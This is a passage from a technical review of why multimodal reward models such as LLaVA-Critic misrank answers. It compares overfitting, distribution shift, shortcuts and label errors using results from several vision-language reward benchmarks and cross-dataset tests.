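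Random labelling errors do less damage than consistent ones. If annotators reverse 20% of clear-cut labels at random, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the reward model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8. This is a reward gap of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in favour of the correct answer, so the model still ranks the answers correctly. Random errors affect test scores more. If the test labels have the same error rate, a reward model that is right 90% of the time would score only 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. But if annotators consistently favour long answers, training on more of their labels will only strengthen the model's preference for length.

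### What each fault predicts

The table shows how four changes are expected to affect accuracy, measured with correct labels on the kind of question where the reward model fails.

| Fault | More data of the same kind | More varied data | Stronger parent model | Better labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict overfitting | Large gain | Some gain, mostly from the extra pairs | Uncertain: it may learn from fewer pairs or memorise more | Some gain: fewer errors to memorise |
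| Failure to transfer | Little gain | Large gain if the data cover the new questions and answers | Some gain | Little gain |
| Shortcut learning | Little gain | Large gain if the new pairs break the cue | Some gain, but the cue still works in training | Little gain, unless the labels created the cue |
| Missing skill | Little gain | Little gain, unless the pairs also teach the skill | Large gain | Little gain |
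| Label error | Gain if errors are random, none if they are consistent | Little gain if the same annotator labels the new pairs | Some gain if errors are irregular | Large gain |

Evidence supports some of these predictions. Geirhos and colleagues report that shortcuts rarely disappear when a dataset grows. Li and colleagues found that going from 3,000 to 79,000 VLFeedback instructions improved accuracy by less than one percentage point on held-out pairs and on other datasets. Larger parent models did better overall in their experiments, but models of every size did poorly on the hardest transfers.

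The effect of a stronger parent model on strict overfitting is harder to predict. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early study of reward models for text summaries, doubling the model's size raised accuracy on unseen comparisons by about 1.8%, compared with 1.1% for doubling the data. At least in that range, the larger models did not memorise so much that their accuracy on unseen comparisons fell.

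If narrow data is the main problem, the "more varied data" column should show the largest gains. But a gain there could mean either that the model had failed to transfer or that it had relied on a shortcut, because varied data can fix both problems. If the varied dataset is also larger, the gain could even come from reducing strict overfitting.

### Should failure to transfer count as overfitting?

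Confusing these terms can lead a developer to miss a problem or choose the wrong remedy. A developer who hears that a reward model overfits will probably check its held-out accuracy. If that is high, the developer may conclude that nothing is wrong, even though the model fails on charts. If it is low, the usual remedies are to train for fewer epochs or collect more pairs from the same source, and neither adds charts to the training set.

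Zhang and colleagues' evidence also doesn't establish strict overfitting, because they don't report LLaVA-Critic's accuracy on its training pairs or on similar held-out pairs. They say it did notably better than its parent model, so at least some of what it learned generalized.

The looser usage has a long history, however. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* uses "overfits" for summaries that get worse because the policy was optimized too far against the reward model. That is a failure under response shift, since the policy produces summaries unlike those the reward model was trained on.

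There is also a principled argument for using "overfitting" in this broader sense. A developer who wants a general reward model can treat VLFeedback as a small sample of the kinds of question people ask about images. A model that does well on the kinds in the sample and badly on the rest has then overfit at the level of question types, just as strict overfitting happens at the level of individual pairs. The line between strict overfitting and distribution shift depends partly on how the developer splits the data. If they hold out random pairs from a dataset that contains charts, a failure on the held-out charts looks like strict overfitting, but if they hold out every chart, a similar failure looks like distribution shift.

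The same remedy may also sometimes help with both problems. Le and colleagues suspect that training on one dataset pulls a model's internal states towards features specific to that dataset. They added a penalty for moving too far from the parent model's internal states, a standard kind of remedy for overfitting. They then measured how far a large reward model outscored its teacher, the smaller model that had labelled its training data. For models trained on one dataset and tested on Anthropic Helpful, the penalty raised that lead from 0.60 to 4.41 percentage points. The penalty did not help in every case, and one large model still scored below its teacher on a new dataset.

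The looser usage is therefore reasonable when training on narrow data has taught a reward model something too specific or damaged an ability its parent model had, but it makes little sense when the parent model could never read the chart.

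## How reward models rank answers in mathematics, charts and specialised fields

Zhang and colleagues say that narrowly trained reward models fail in mathematics, charts and specialised fields, but their evidence is a test of one such model, LLaVA-Critic, on 170 pairs of answers. It did much worse than GPT-4o, but the test has no separate scores for any of those subjects. Other benchmarks do give separate scores. In one, LLaVA-Critic ranks answers to mathematics questions less accurately than answers about photographs, but GPT-4o's accuracy drops nearly as much on the same pairs. In another, open general models not trained as judges often score close to chance on mathematics.

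### The 170 pairs behind the claim

Zhang and colleagues drew their test, MM-RLHF-RewardBench, from their own dataset. They say they took ten random examples from each of five categories. Three categories contain questions about images, with multiple-choice, long or short answers, and the other two are safety and video. Human annotators ranked several answers to each question, so one question produces several pairs of answers.

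Most of the answers about images came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two open models with 72 billion parameters each. The annotators wrote a correct answer when all the answers to a question were equally poor, and added errors to make a worse one when all were equally good.

LLaVA-Critic was tested in two ways, by scoring each answer separately and by comparing the two answers in a pair. The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent. Xiong and colleagues trained LLaVA-Critic from LLaVA-OV-7B.

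| Category | LLaVA-OV-7B | LLaVA-Critic, single answers | LLaVA-Critic, pairs | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 14 | 38 | 23 | 69 |
| Long answers | 11 | 49 | 54 | 95 |
| Short answers | 29 | 38 | 24 | 56 |
| Safety | 41 | 62 | 28 | 72 |
| Video | 32 | 40 | 52 | 80 |
| Overall | 24 | 45 | 35 | 74 |

The overall gap between LLaVA-Critic and GPT-4o is probably real. With 170 independent pairs, an accuracy near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 7.5 points. The true margin is wider because judges tend to get pairs that share a question right or wrong together. Zhang and colleagues also report the share of questions for which a judge ranks every pair correctly. These shares are all multiples of a tenth in four categories and multiples of a sixth in safety, which suggests ten questions in each of the four categories and six in safety, or 46 in all. Even if each question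 counted as a single observation, the margin would be about 14 points, and the smaller of the two overall gaps is 29 points.

Scores for the separate categories are much less reliable. Each category has 34 pairs on average, which gives a margin of error of about 17 points before allowing for shared questions. LLaVA-Critic scored 38% on multiple choice and 49% on long answers, but a model equally good at both could easily get those scores.

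### Scores below 50%

LLaVA-Critic does worse than random guessing overall in both modes, and the model it was built on scores 11% on long answers. A judge that is wrong that often must be responding to some real difference between the answers, unless the scoring counts something other than a wrong choice as an error.

The most likely explanation is that ties, or outputs with no usable verdict, counted as wrong. This is an inference, because Zhang and colleagues do not explain how they treated either, but it fits what Xiong and colleagues observed about the parent model. LLaVA-OneVision, the family that includes LLaVA-OV-7B, often gave every answer the same verdict, such as "Tie" on one benchmark and a score of 6 on another. LLaVA-Critic can also output a tie, and when it scores answers one at a time, it can give two of them the same score.

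If a judge ties on a share t of the pairs and ranks a share a of the rest correctly, and ties count as errors, its score is

(1 − t) × a.

A model that tied on 52% of the pairs and guessed on the rest would score 24%, as the parent model did. LLaVA-Critic may have scored 45% by tying on 30% of the pairs and ranking 64% of the rest correctly. In that case, it would score 60% if ties counted as half right.

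Ties are still a problem, because they don't help a user choose between two answers. But a model that can't separate two answers needs a different remedy from one that confidently prefers the worse one. It may only need a finer scale, or a comparison of the probabilities it gives to each verdict. The scores in the table don't distinguish ties from confident errors.

### Formats and subjects

The image categories group questions by question and answer format. The multiple-choice category mixes mathematics with general visual questions, reading text in images and recognising icons. A question is "long" if GPT-4o's answer exceeds 128 characters and "short" if it has fewer. The 46 could include several chart questions or none. The results therefore give no separate accuracy for mathematics or charts.

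Long answers typically come from requests for detailed captions or complex descriptions, the kind of material that makes up much of LLaVA-Critic's training data. If narrow training were the main problem, LLaVA-Critic should come closest to GPT-4o on long answers. When it scores answers singly, however, it is furthest behind on long answers, by 46 points, compared with 31 on multiple choice and 18 on short answers. When it compares pairs, it trails by 41 points on long answers, 46 on multiple choice and 32 on short answers.

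Compared with the model it was trained from, though, LLaVA-Critic shows the pattern that Zhang and colleagues describe. Training raised its accuracy on long answers by 38 or 43 points, depending on the mode. Accuracy on multiple choice rose by 24 or 9 points, while accuracy on short answers rose by 9 points in one mode and fell by 5 in the other. This is weak evidence because there were so few questions, but it suggests that the training helped most with the kind of answers it contained. Some of the gain may also come from declaring fewer ties.

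LLaVA-Critic's poor result on long answers is surprising because the model did well on conversation elsewhere. Xiong and colleagues tested it on 2,000 pairs from WildVision Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers to their own questions about images. With ties excluded, the 7-billion-parameter version agreed with the human verdict on 72.2% of pairs and GPT-4o on 73.4%. That gap is about one point, compared with more than 40 in Zhang and colleagues' test. Both sets are conversations, so subject matter can't explain the difference. More likely explanations are the stronger models that wrote the answers in Zhang and colleagues' test, the annotators' deliberate errors and the handling of ties.

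### LLaVA-Critic on photographs, mathematics and charts

Xiong and colleagues also tested LLaVA-Critic on MLLM-as-a-Judge, a benchmark of human judgments on answers to questions from 14 datasets, and these results are broken down by subject. The benchmark has 5,719 comparisons, about 400 per dataset, and none of its tasks or prompts appear in LLaVA-Critic's training data. The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent, excluding ties.

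| Judge | Photographs (COCO) | Graphics | Mathematics | Charts | All 14 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OV-7B | 46.2 | 53.0 | 43.4 | 54.3 | 55.0 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 77.1 | 75.8 | 59.6 | 48.8 | 68.9 |
| LLaVA-OV-72B | 69.1 | 71.4 | 62.3 | 57.0 | 70.1 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 76.2 | 75.5 | 63.7 | 52.8 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 77.4 | 83.5 | 62.8 | 51.3 | 73.6 |

The small LLaVA-Critic ranks answers about COCO photographs almost exactly as well as GPT-4o does, but it is 17.5 points worse on mathematics and no better than guessing on charts. These results are better evidence for the premise than anything in the 170 pairs.

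However, LLaVA-Critic scored higher on mathematics than the model it was trained from. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 59.6%, compared with 43.4% for its parent. Part of that rise probably reflects fewer unusable verdicts, since the parent scored below 50% on photographs as well. The 72-billion-parameter pair gives a cleaner comparison because the parent was already a competent judge. Training raised that model's score by 7.1 points on COCO and 1.4 on mathematics, so it learned something from the critic data about judging descriptions of photographs but hardly anything about judging mathematics.

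Both versions lost accuracy on charts, by 5.5 and 4.2 points. With about 400 comparisons or fewer, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of at least 5 points, so neither loss is strong evidence on its own. Accuracy also fell on MM-Vet, the test of combined skills, by 4.4 points in the small model and 11.2 in the large one. Unfamiliar material would be a surprising cause of the MM-Vet loss, because some of LLaVA-Critic's training ratings follow MM-Vet's marking instructions.

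In the benchmark's original results, GPT-4V ranked 84.9% of the chart pairs correctly. When Xiong and colleagues reran GPT-4V with the benchmark's own code, it ranked 49.5% correctly. Its scores for mathematics and for text in images also fell, but by only about 14 points each. Every model in the rerun scored between 44% and 57% on charts, whatever its size or training. Charts may have been very hard for all of them, or something may have gone wrong with those pairs. Either way, the chart scores are not evidence that narrow training harms a reward model.

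LLaVA-Critic looks better on charts when it scores single answers. Its scores correlate with human scores at 0.42 for the small model and 0.55 for the large one, compared with 0.27 and 0.29 for their respective parent models. GPT-4o reaches 0.57. On mathematics, the small model reaches 0.36, up from 0.10 for its parent, and GPT-4o reaches 0.46. These correlations pool answers to many different questions, so a judge can do well partly by detecting which questions tend to get bad answers. Best-of-N requires the harder task of distinguishing between several answers to the same question.

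### VL-RewardBench and the hardest pairs

Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) built *VL-RewardBench* to test general vision-language models as judges. It has 1,250 answer pairs, of which 183 cover general questions, 749 hallucination and 318 reasoning. They collected the general and hallucination pairs from existing preference datasets. To select hard pairs, they had four small models judge each one three times, with the answers in random order, and kept it only if every model's majority verdict was wrong. Human annotators then reviewed the remaining 3,785 pairs and removed those with wrong labels, poor images or two acceptable answers, which left 932.

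The questions in the reasoning pairs come from MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions in many subjects, and from the most diagram-dependent parts of MathVerse, a set of visual mathematics problems. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the answers. Li, Wei and colleagues paired only answers whose lengths differed by less than 10%, so that preferring the longer one would not help a judge. GPT-4o drafted the labels and people checked them against the known solutions.

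Each judge voted five times on every pair. The table gives the accuracy of each judge's majority verdict, in percent, for six of the 16 models.

| Judge | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 32.2 | 20.1 | 57.1 | 36.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 38.1 | 32.8 | 58.0 | 43.0 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 42.6 | 57.3 | 61.7 | 53.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.4 | 55.0 | 62.3 | 53.6 |
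| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.8 | 72.5 | 64.2 | 62.5 |
| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 67.6 | 70.5 | 62.4 |

Scores below 50% reflect a judge's performance on unusually deceptive pairs. The filter kept pairs on which small models rank the wrong answer higher, and larger models evidently make some of the same mistakes. When Li, Wei and colleagues drew pairs at random with the same mix of tasks, Gemini models scored above 95%.

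The filter also complicates the paper's best-known finding, that judges fail mainly at perception and less at reasoning. Li, Wei and colleagues labelled the filtered pairs by the type of mistake in the worse answer. GPT-4o-mini misjudged 67.9% of the pairs with a mistake about whether an object was present, and Qwen2-VL-7B misjudged 80.9% of those that involved recognition, such as reading text or identifying a scene. The average error rate on the reasoning pairs was 41.8%. But the perception pairs were included because small models, including Qwen2-VL-7B itself, had failed on them, while the reasoning pairs were not filtered this way. This procedure would produce a higher error rate on perception even if perception and reasoning were equally difficult.

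The same bias affects the comparison between model sizes. The error rate on counting fell from 74.1% with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL to 55.9% with the 72-billion-parameter version, whereas larger models' error rates on reasoning were only 6 percentage points lower on average. Part of the improvement in counting may be because the larger model had no role in choosing the pairs.

Li, Wei and colleagues also tested LLaVA-Critic on the pairs where they could extract a score for each answer. It averaged 52.9% when scoring answers singly and 47.4% when comparing them, against about 38% for the model it was built on. When scoring answers singly, the 7-billion-parameter model matched Llama-3.2-90B. It may have had an unfair advantage, because some of the hallucination pairs come from RLHF-V, which also supplied some of its training comparisons.

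The reasoning pairs don't have this problem because Li, Wei and colleagues made them from scratch. LLaVA-Critic scored 60.0% when comparing answers on these pairs. Its parent model scored 57.1% on the full set, Qwen2-VL-72B 58.0% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 62.3%. With 318 pairs, the margin of error is about 5 points, so LLaVA-Critic is roughly level with these models and clearly behind only GPT-4o. GPT-4o's lead is a little suspect because that model wrote some of the answers and drafted the labels.

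Taking a majority vote over repeated judgments from the same model does not reliably improve its results. GPT-4o's average rose from 60.3% with one vote to 62.7% with seven, but Qwen2-VL-72B and Molmo-72B each lost about 2 points when they went from one vote to five. Majority voting removes random errors, but it makes an error more likely when the model already makes it most of the time.

VL-RewardBench scores seem to reflect how useful a judge is in practice. Li, Wei and colleagues had six judges pick the best of eight answers to MMMU-Pro questions. With GPT-4o as the judge, the accuracy of LLaVA-OneVision-7B rose from 35.7% to 52.5%. Across the six judges, the gain in accuracy correlated with the VL-RewardBench score at 0.91 for one answering model and 0.95 for another. A judge that fails on many deceptive pairs can therefore still be useful for selecting answers to specialised questions.

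### Expert-checked mathematics, code and knowledge

Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) took more care over specialised subjects in *Multimodal RewardBench*. Its 5,211 triplets each contain a question, a better answer and a worse one. It covers general correctness, general preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and short visual questions. They did not select pairs to defeat particular judges, so 50% is a fair baseline in most categories.

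The 514 mathematics pairs use questions from MathVista, which include geometry problems and statistics questions about charts. For each question, one model wrote ten solutions, and Yasunaga and colleagues paired a solution that reached the right answer with one that didn't. Because the same model wrote both, a judge can't pick the right solution by recognising a better model's style. Three experts then checked the reasoning in each solution with the right answer, and the benchmark excludes the roughly 40% whose reasoning was flawed.

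The 630 knowledge pairs follow the same procedure with MMMU-Pro questions in 30 subjects, including medicine and business. Specialists in each subject annotated the pairs for $250 an hour. The 582 coding pairs also involve images. In some, the task is to write or debug Python code for charts and plots, and in others it is to reproduce an equation, table or algorithm in LaTeX, a typesetting language.

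The table shows accuracy in percent for seven of the eight judges.

| Judge | General preference | Knowledge | Mathematics | Coding | Short visual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.8 | 73.9 | 68.6 | 65.1 | 85.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 67.7 | 66.3 | 68.9 | 55.5 | 87.2 |
| GPT-4o | 69.0 | 72.0 | 67.6 | 62.1 | 87.2 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 68.4 | 61.2 | 56.3 | 53.1 | 77.1 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 65.8 | 55.5 | 50.6 | 51.7 | 55.8 |
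| Aria | 63.5 | 55.5 | 50.3 | 54.2 | 64.2 |
| Molmo-7B | 59.4 | 54.6 | 50.7 | 53.4 | 60.3 |

The margin of error on mathematics is about 4 points, so the three smallest open models are indistinguishable from guessing. Llama-3.2-90B does slightly better than guessing. All the judges are general models, and Yasunaga and colleagues note that few scalar reward models for images were publicly available to test.

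All three commercial models score lowest on coding among these categories. This is relevant to the claim about charts because 282 of the coding pairs involve chart or plot images. But writing plotting code and reading a chart are different skills, and the benchmark reports a single score for Python and LaTeX together. It also has no separate score for medicine, which is one of 30 subject areas in the knowledge category.

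Both benchmarks tested models from 2024 or earlier, so their top accuracies, 72% overall on Multimodal RewardBench and 62.5% on VL-RewardBench, do not show how well a general model would judge in late 2026. The scores are useful here because they show how models from LLaVA-Critic's time did on the same kinds of question.

### Step-by-step solutions to visual mathematics

In *VILBENCH*, Tu, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested whether general models could pick out good solutions to visual problems. GPT-4o wrote 24 solutions to each question, and seven vision-language models, including GPT-4o itself, scored every step from 1 to 5. From these scores the researchers calculated an outcome reward, which uses only the score of the final step, and a process reward, which uses the scores of all the steps. The solution with the highest reward became the answer.

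The comparison used five benchmarks, including MathVista, MathVerse and MMMU-Pro. Outcome rewards did slightly better on four of the five, by 0.3 points on average, which is unexpected because scoring every step usually gives better guidance in text-only mathematics. Process rewards did 1.7 points better on the fifth, RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes. Averaging the scores of the last two steps did slightly better than either method.

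The MathVerse result is the most relevant because Tu and colleagues could separate problems that rely mainly on the text from those that rely mainly on the diagram. The table compares the accuracy of GPT-4o's single most likely answer with its accuracy after selection, averaged over the seven judges.

| Method | Text-dominant problems | Diagram-dominant problems |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer, no judge | 58.9 | 51.0 |
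| Selection by outcome reward | 62.2 | 49.0 |
| Selection by process reward | 62.0 | 48.9 |

The judges helped with mathematics when the necessary information was in the text, but when it was in the diagram, GPT-4o would have done slightly better without them. Tu and colleagues infer that current models are better at criticising text than at checking it against a picture.

The loss of about 2 points is small, and the comparison puts the judges at a slight disadvantage. Solutions sampled with some randomness are often worse on average than the model's single most likely answer, so a judge could pick better than chance from the pool and still score below the first row. Even so, the gain of 3 points on text-dominant problems didn't carry over to the diagrams. "Mathematics" is therefore too broad a category for the premise, because a judge may be adequate at algebra but poor at geometry problems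 that rely on a figure.

GPT-4o was the strongest of the seven at answering questions but did poorly as a judge. Tu and colleagues suspect that it gives answers too much credit. If most solutions get high marks, ties again keep the scores from separating them. Models that were more accurate on a benchmark tended to give better outcome rewards, but their accuracy had almost no relation to the quality of their process rewards.

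The VILBENCH test set contains 600 questions from the same five benchmarks. Tu and colleagues chose questions on which open models did well with process rewards and worse with outcome rewards. Process rewards gave 31.1% accuracy on GPT-4o's solutions, and outcome rewards gave 28.1%. The choice of questions largely explains why process rewards scored higher, so the result isn't evidence that visual problems in general need step-by-step scores.

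### Weaknesses that general models share

General models show the same weakness in mathematics on MLLM-as-a-Judge, which suggests that narrow preference data is not the main reason for bad rankings there. GPT-4o's accuracy is 14.6 points lower on mathematics than on COCO photographs, compared with drops of 17.5 points for the small LLaVA-Critic and 12.5 for the large one. On charts, GPT-4o is within 3 points of both.

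Critic training widened the large LLaVA-Critic's gap between photographs and mathematics mainly by improving its accuracy with photographs. Its parent model falls by only 6.8 points, but it is less accurate than the trained version with photographs and slightly less accurate on mathematics, so its smaller fall is not evidence that the training did damage.

Multimodal RewardBench shows the same pattern in models not trained specifically as judges. Llama-3.2-90B is within a point of GPT-4o on general preference but 11 points behind on mathematics. Llama-3.2-11B is 3 points behind on preference and 17 behind on mathematics, where it does no better than chance. An inability to solve the problems explains these gaps more simply than overfitting to conversation does. The commercial models, which are stronger at mathematics, are almost as accurate there as on general preference.

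Narrow training may still be partly responsible. LLaVA-Critic's results fit Zhang and colleagues' account in one respect, because its training helped a great deal with photographs and much less with mathematics. Tu and colleagues describe the opposite pattern in URSA, a reward model trained on over a million examples, which they say helps greatly with visual mathematics but cannot generalise to broader vision-language tasks.

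The claim that such reward models "fail to provide effective reward signals" is nonetheless too strong for mathematics. LLaVA-Critic reached about 60% accuracy on two separate benchmarks, which is a weak signal, but much larger open models were about as accurate at the time. Given one right and one wrong solution, a judge with that accuracy picks the right one about six times in ten, compared with five by chance. The claim could be true for charts, but in the best available scores GPT-4o and the narrowly trained model are equally close to chance.

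## Testing a reward model on another preference dataset

If narrow data causes bad rankings, a reward model trained on a broad dataset should rank unfamiliar pairs better than one trained on a narrow dataset, even when both start from the same initial model. Two teams have tested this on VLFeedback, POVID and RLHF-V. In both tests, VLFeedback, the broadest of the three, produced the reward model that transferred best. Cutting VLFeedback to under 4% of its size made almost no difference, so its size doesn't explain the result. However, the datasets also differ in how their creators built the pairs, which may matter more than the range of questions.

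In a cross-dataset test, researchers hold out some pairs from each dataset, train a separate reward model on each dataset's remaining pairs, and test every model on every held-out set. Three datasets give nine accuracies, three in-distribution and six out-of-distribution.

### Reward models that prefer the worse answer

The earliest such test of these datasets seems to be by Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues, in *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (July 2024). They built reward models from two versions of LLaVA, each with 7 billion parameters. The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent.

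| Parent model | Trained on | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | VLFeedback | 81 | 61 | 54 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | POVID | 56 | 99 | 24 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | RLHF-V | 52 | 12 | 86 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | VLFeedback | 82 | 76 | 53 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | POVID | 59 | 99 | 34 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | POVID and RLHF-V | 63 | 97 | 68 |

The reward model trained on RLHF-V gave the worse answer a higher score in 88% of the POVID pairs, so it must have learned to reward something that correlates with worse answers in that dataset.

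The cause is probably how the answers were edited. Both datasets pair an original answer with an edited version of it, but the original is the better answer in POVID and the worse one in RLHF-V. Amirloo and colleagues suspect that their reward models learned to recognise the original, which would produce the right ranking on one dataset and the reverse on the other.

Subject matter can't explain a result like this, because both datasets consist mainly of descriptions of everyday images and general questions about them. The narrowness here comes from how the preference pairs were produced, not from the lack of charts and mathematics that Zhang and colleagues criticize in their paper *MM-RLHF*.

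Training on both datasets together removed the conflict. The combined LLaVA-1.6 model ranked 97% of POVID pairs and 68% of RLHF-V pairs correctly. But it reached only 63% on VLFeedback, and the combined LLaVA-1.5 model reached 53%. Learning to spot edits in both directions apparently does little to help a reward model compare answers that different models wrote separately.

Amirloo and colleagues attribute VLFeedback's better transfer to its larger size and greater diversity, but don't separate the effects of the two. They also suspect that ranking sampled answers, as VLFeedback does, suits a reward model better than constructing minimally different pairs. Consistent with this, reinforcement learning with their POVID-trained reward model collapsed. But even the reward models trained on VLFeedback scored close to chance on RLHF-V.

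### The same test with a stronger parent

Li, Wen and colleagues repeated the experiment with InternVL2-8B, a newer vision-language model with 8 billion parameters. They held out 1,000 instructions from VLFeedback and 400 from each of the other datasets, and made sure no image appeared in both the training and test sets. They also trained on two random samples of VLFeedback.

| Trained on | Training instructions | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V | Average on the other two datasets |
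|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 79,000 | 87.1 | 89.5 | 69.0 | 79.3 |
| VLFeedback | 5,000 | 86.4 | 88.5 | 68.3 | 78.4 |
| VLFeedback | 3,000 | 86.3 | 90.3 | 67.3 | 78.8 |
| POVID | 16,000 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 47.8 | 53.9 |
| RLHF-V | 5,000 | 67.5 | 75.0 | 87.0 | 71.3 |

With the full datasets, the average is 91.4% in-distribution and 68.1% out-of-distribution. That gap of about 23 points is the best-known evidence that multimodal reward models generalise badly.

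Results varied considerably around the average. The VLFeedback model did slightly better on POVID than on its own held-out pairs, probably because errors planted by GPT-4V are easier to catch than the differences between two ordinary answers. Comparing models on the same test pairs controls for such differences in difficulty. On RLHF-V, the model trained on RLHF-V scored 87.0%, the one trained on VLFeedback 69.0% and the one trained on POVID 47.8%. The last score is consistent with guessing, since the margin of error for 400 pairs is about 5 points.

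All three models had the same parent model, so a general weakness in the parent can't explain their differences. The 87.0% may not reflect any skill at reading images, however. Li, Wen and colleagues attribute much of the drop to text-only shortcuts, which would also inflate the in-distribution scores.

The datasets also use slightly different criteria for what makes an answer better. Li, Wen and colleagues assume that all three reward faithful and helpful answers, which is roughly true. But RLHF-V rewards almost only fewer hallucinations, while GPT-4V's ratings in VLFeedback also reward helpfulness. A reward model that had learned GPT-4V's preferences perfectly would still misjudge some pairs in RLHF-V. Some of the 18-point gap may therefore come from the change in criteria, and training on more varied images would not reduce that part.

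### The amount of data

The random samples are strong evidence that VLFeedback's success isn't due to its size, although it is by far the largest of the three datasets. Reducing it from 79,000 instructions to 3,000 lowered the out-of-distribution average from 79.3% to 78.8%. On POVID, the smallest sample did slightly better than the full set, though the difference is well within the margin of error.

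The smallest sample also has fewer instructions than either of the other datasets, but the reward model trained on it transferred better. That model scored 90.3% on POVID, compared with 75.0% for the RLHF-V model, and 67.3% on RLHF-V, compared with 47.8% for the POVID model.

Counting instructions makes the comparison look slightly fairer than it is, because each VLFeedback instruction yields about five pairs. The 3,000 instructions could therefore supply about 15,000 pairs, which is close to POVID's 16,000 but nearly three times as many as RLHF-V has. RLHF-V's reward model outscored POVID's on VLFeedback, 67.5% to 60.0%, though it had only a third as many pairs.

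A random sample of 3,000 VLFeedback instructions would still include roughly 500 about text-rich images and 300 about medical ones, with answers from all twelve models. The experiment varied size and held breadth fixed, so it rules out size as the main cause, at least down to 3,000 instructions. It doesn't show which kind of breadth matters. VLFeedback has more sources of questions than POVID, many more answer models, and ranked answers instead of planted errors, and any of these differences could be responsible.

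Zhang, Yang and colleagues found in *BaseReward* that the sizes of different preference datasets are also a poor guide to how well reward models trained on them perform. They trained a separate reward model on each of eleven datasets and tested them all on the same benchmarks. The model trained on Omni-Align's 120,000 multimodal pairs scored 46.0% on VL-RewardBench, while the one trained on 83,000 pairs from RLAIF-V, whose labels come from AI feedback, scored 73.2%. The model trained on MMPR's 2 million pairs scored 78.7%, only 3 points above the one trained on a mixed dataset a tenth of the size.

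### The parent model

Changing the parent model made far more difference than changing the amount of data. With VLFeedback as the training set, accuracy on POVID was 61% for LLaVA-1.5, 76% for LLaVA-1.6 and 89.5% for InternVL2-8B. In-distribution accuracy varied much less, from 81% to 87.1%. The gap was largest for models trained on RLHF-V and tested on POVID, where the LLaVA-1.5 model scored 12%, ranking most pairs backwards, and the InternVL2 model scored 75%. The two teams used nearly the same preference data but different test splits and training settings, so the parent model may not account for all of the difference.

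Parameter count seems to matter less. Li, Wen and colleagues also ran the test with InternVL2 models of 2 and 4 billion parameters. Accuracy rose with size overall, but all three sizes did badly when trained on POVID and tested on RLHF-V. In *BaseReward*, the Qwen2.5-VL family scored 71.1% on VL-RewardBench with 3 billion parameters, 79.8% with 7 billion and 82.8% with 32 billion. InternVL3 gained only one point between 2 and 8 billion parameters, reaching 74.8%, 5 points below the similarly sized Qwen model.

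These results weaken the claim that narrow data alone causes the failures. A good parent model can make up for much of what the preference data leave out, though it didn't do so for POVID.

### Mathematics, charts and code

None of the three datasets focuses on mathematics or charts, so none of the nine accuracies in a cross-dataset test measures performance on either. The tests show that reward models can fail on another dataset even when the images are still everyday ones. Accuracy would plausibly be lower on geometry problems, but this is a guess.

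These tests also fit awkwardly with Zhang and colleagues' argument, because VLFeedback, one of their examples of limited diversity, transfers best. The tests support the general idea that broader data helps, but they don't show that VLFeedback is too narrow.

*BaseReward* addresses the disputed subjects more directly because it reports scores by subject. All its reward models were trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The table shows the percentage accuracy of models trained on three of the multimodal datasets. R1-Reward is a mixture that includes MM-RLHF, VLFeedback and RLHF-V.

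| Trained on | Pairs | VL-RewardBench, hallucination | VL-RewardBench, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 83,000 | 92.4 | 55.4 |
| MMPR | 2 million | 95.5 | 60.7 |
| R1-Reward | 200,000 | 78.4 | 68.6 |

This fits the narrow-data account rather well. The model trained on RLAIF-V was excellent at detecting hallucinations but barely better than guessing on reasoning. The mixture scored 13 points higher than RLAIF-V on reasoning, and MMPR's far greater size didn't close the gap. But the datasets also differ in their labels and answers, so breadth is only one possible reason.

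All the reward models had difficulty with code that involves images. The highest published score for any training set is 57.2%, with the R1-Reward mixture. Zhang, Yang and colleagues conclude that specialised tasks need dedicated training data.

Their own comparison of reward-model designs casts doubt on that. On the same preference data, a scalar reward model scored 49.3% on coding, while a generative one that reasons at length and was trained further by reinforcement learning scored 79.6%. The generative model also learned from reasoning written by GPT-4o, but it needed no new coding pairs, and Zhang, Yang and colleagues credit its advantage mainly to knowledge the parent model already had. A scalar model's failure on a specialised subject is therefore weak evidence that the preference data lacked something essential.

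### Tests with the number of pairs held fixed

Training every reward model on the same number of pairs makes a test of diversity fairer. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) did this for text in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* They took 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets, trained a linear scoring layer on top of the same frozen language model, and tested every version on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general requests.

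They explain the results partly by "connectivity", a measure of how well the training comparisons cover the test comparisons. Take two scoring functions, f and g. For each training pair, work out the gap that each function puts between the two answers. Then

connectivity = the smallest possible value of mean[(gap_f − gap_g)²] / variance[f − g],

where the mean is over training pairs, the variance is over test answers to the same question, and the search for the smallest value covers every f and g that the model could represent.

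Suppose that f and g agree about every photograph in the training set but rank answers about charts in opposite orders. The numerator is zero, so the connectivity is zero. More photographs of the same kind won't help, because nothing in them distinguishes the good function from the bad one. Connectivity makes the worry about narrow data precise. Because it depends on the test, it can be low between a varied dataset and a particular use, or high when the dataset and the use are both narrow.

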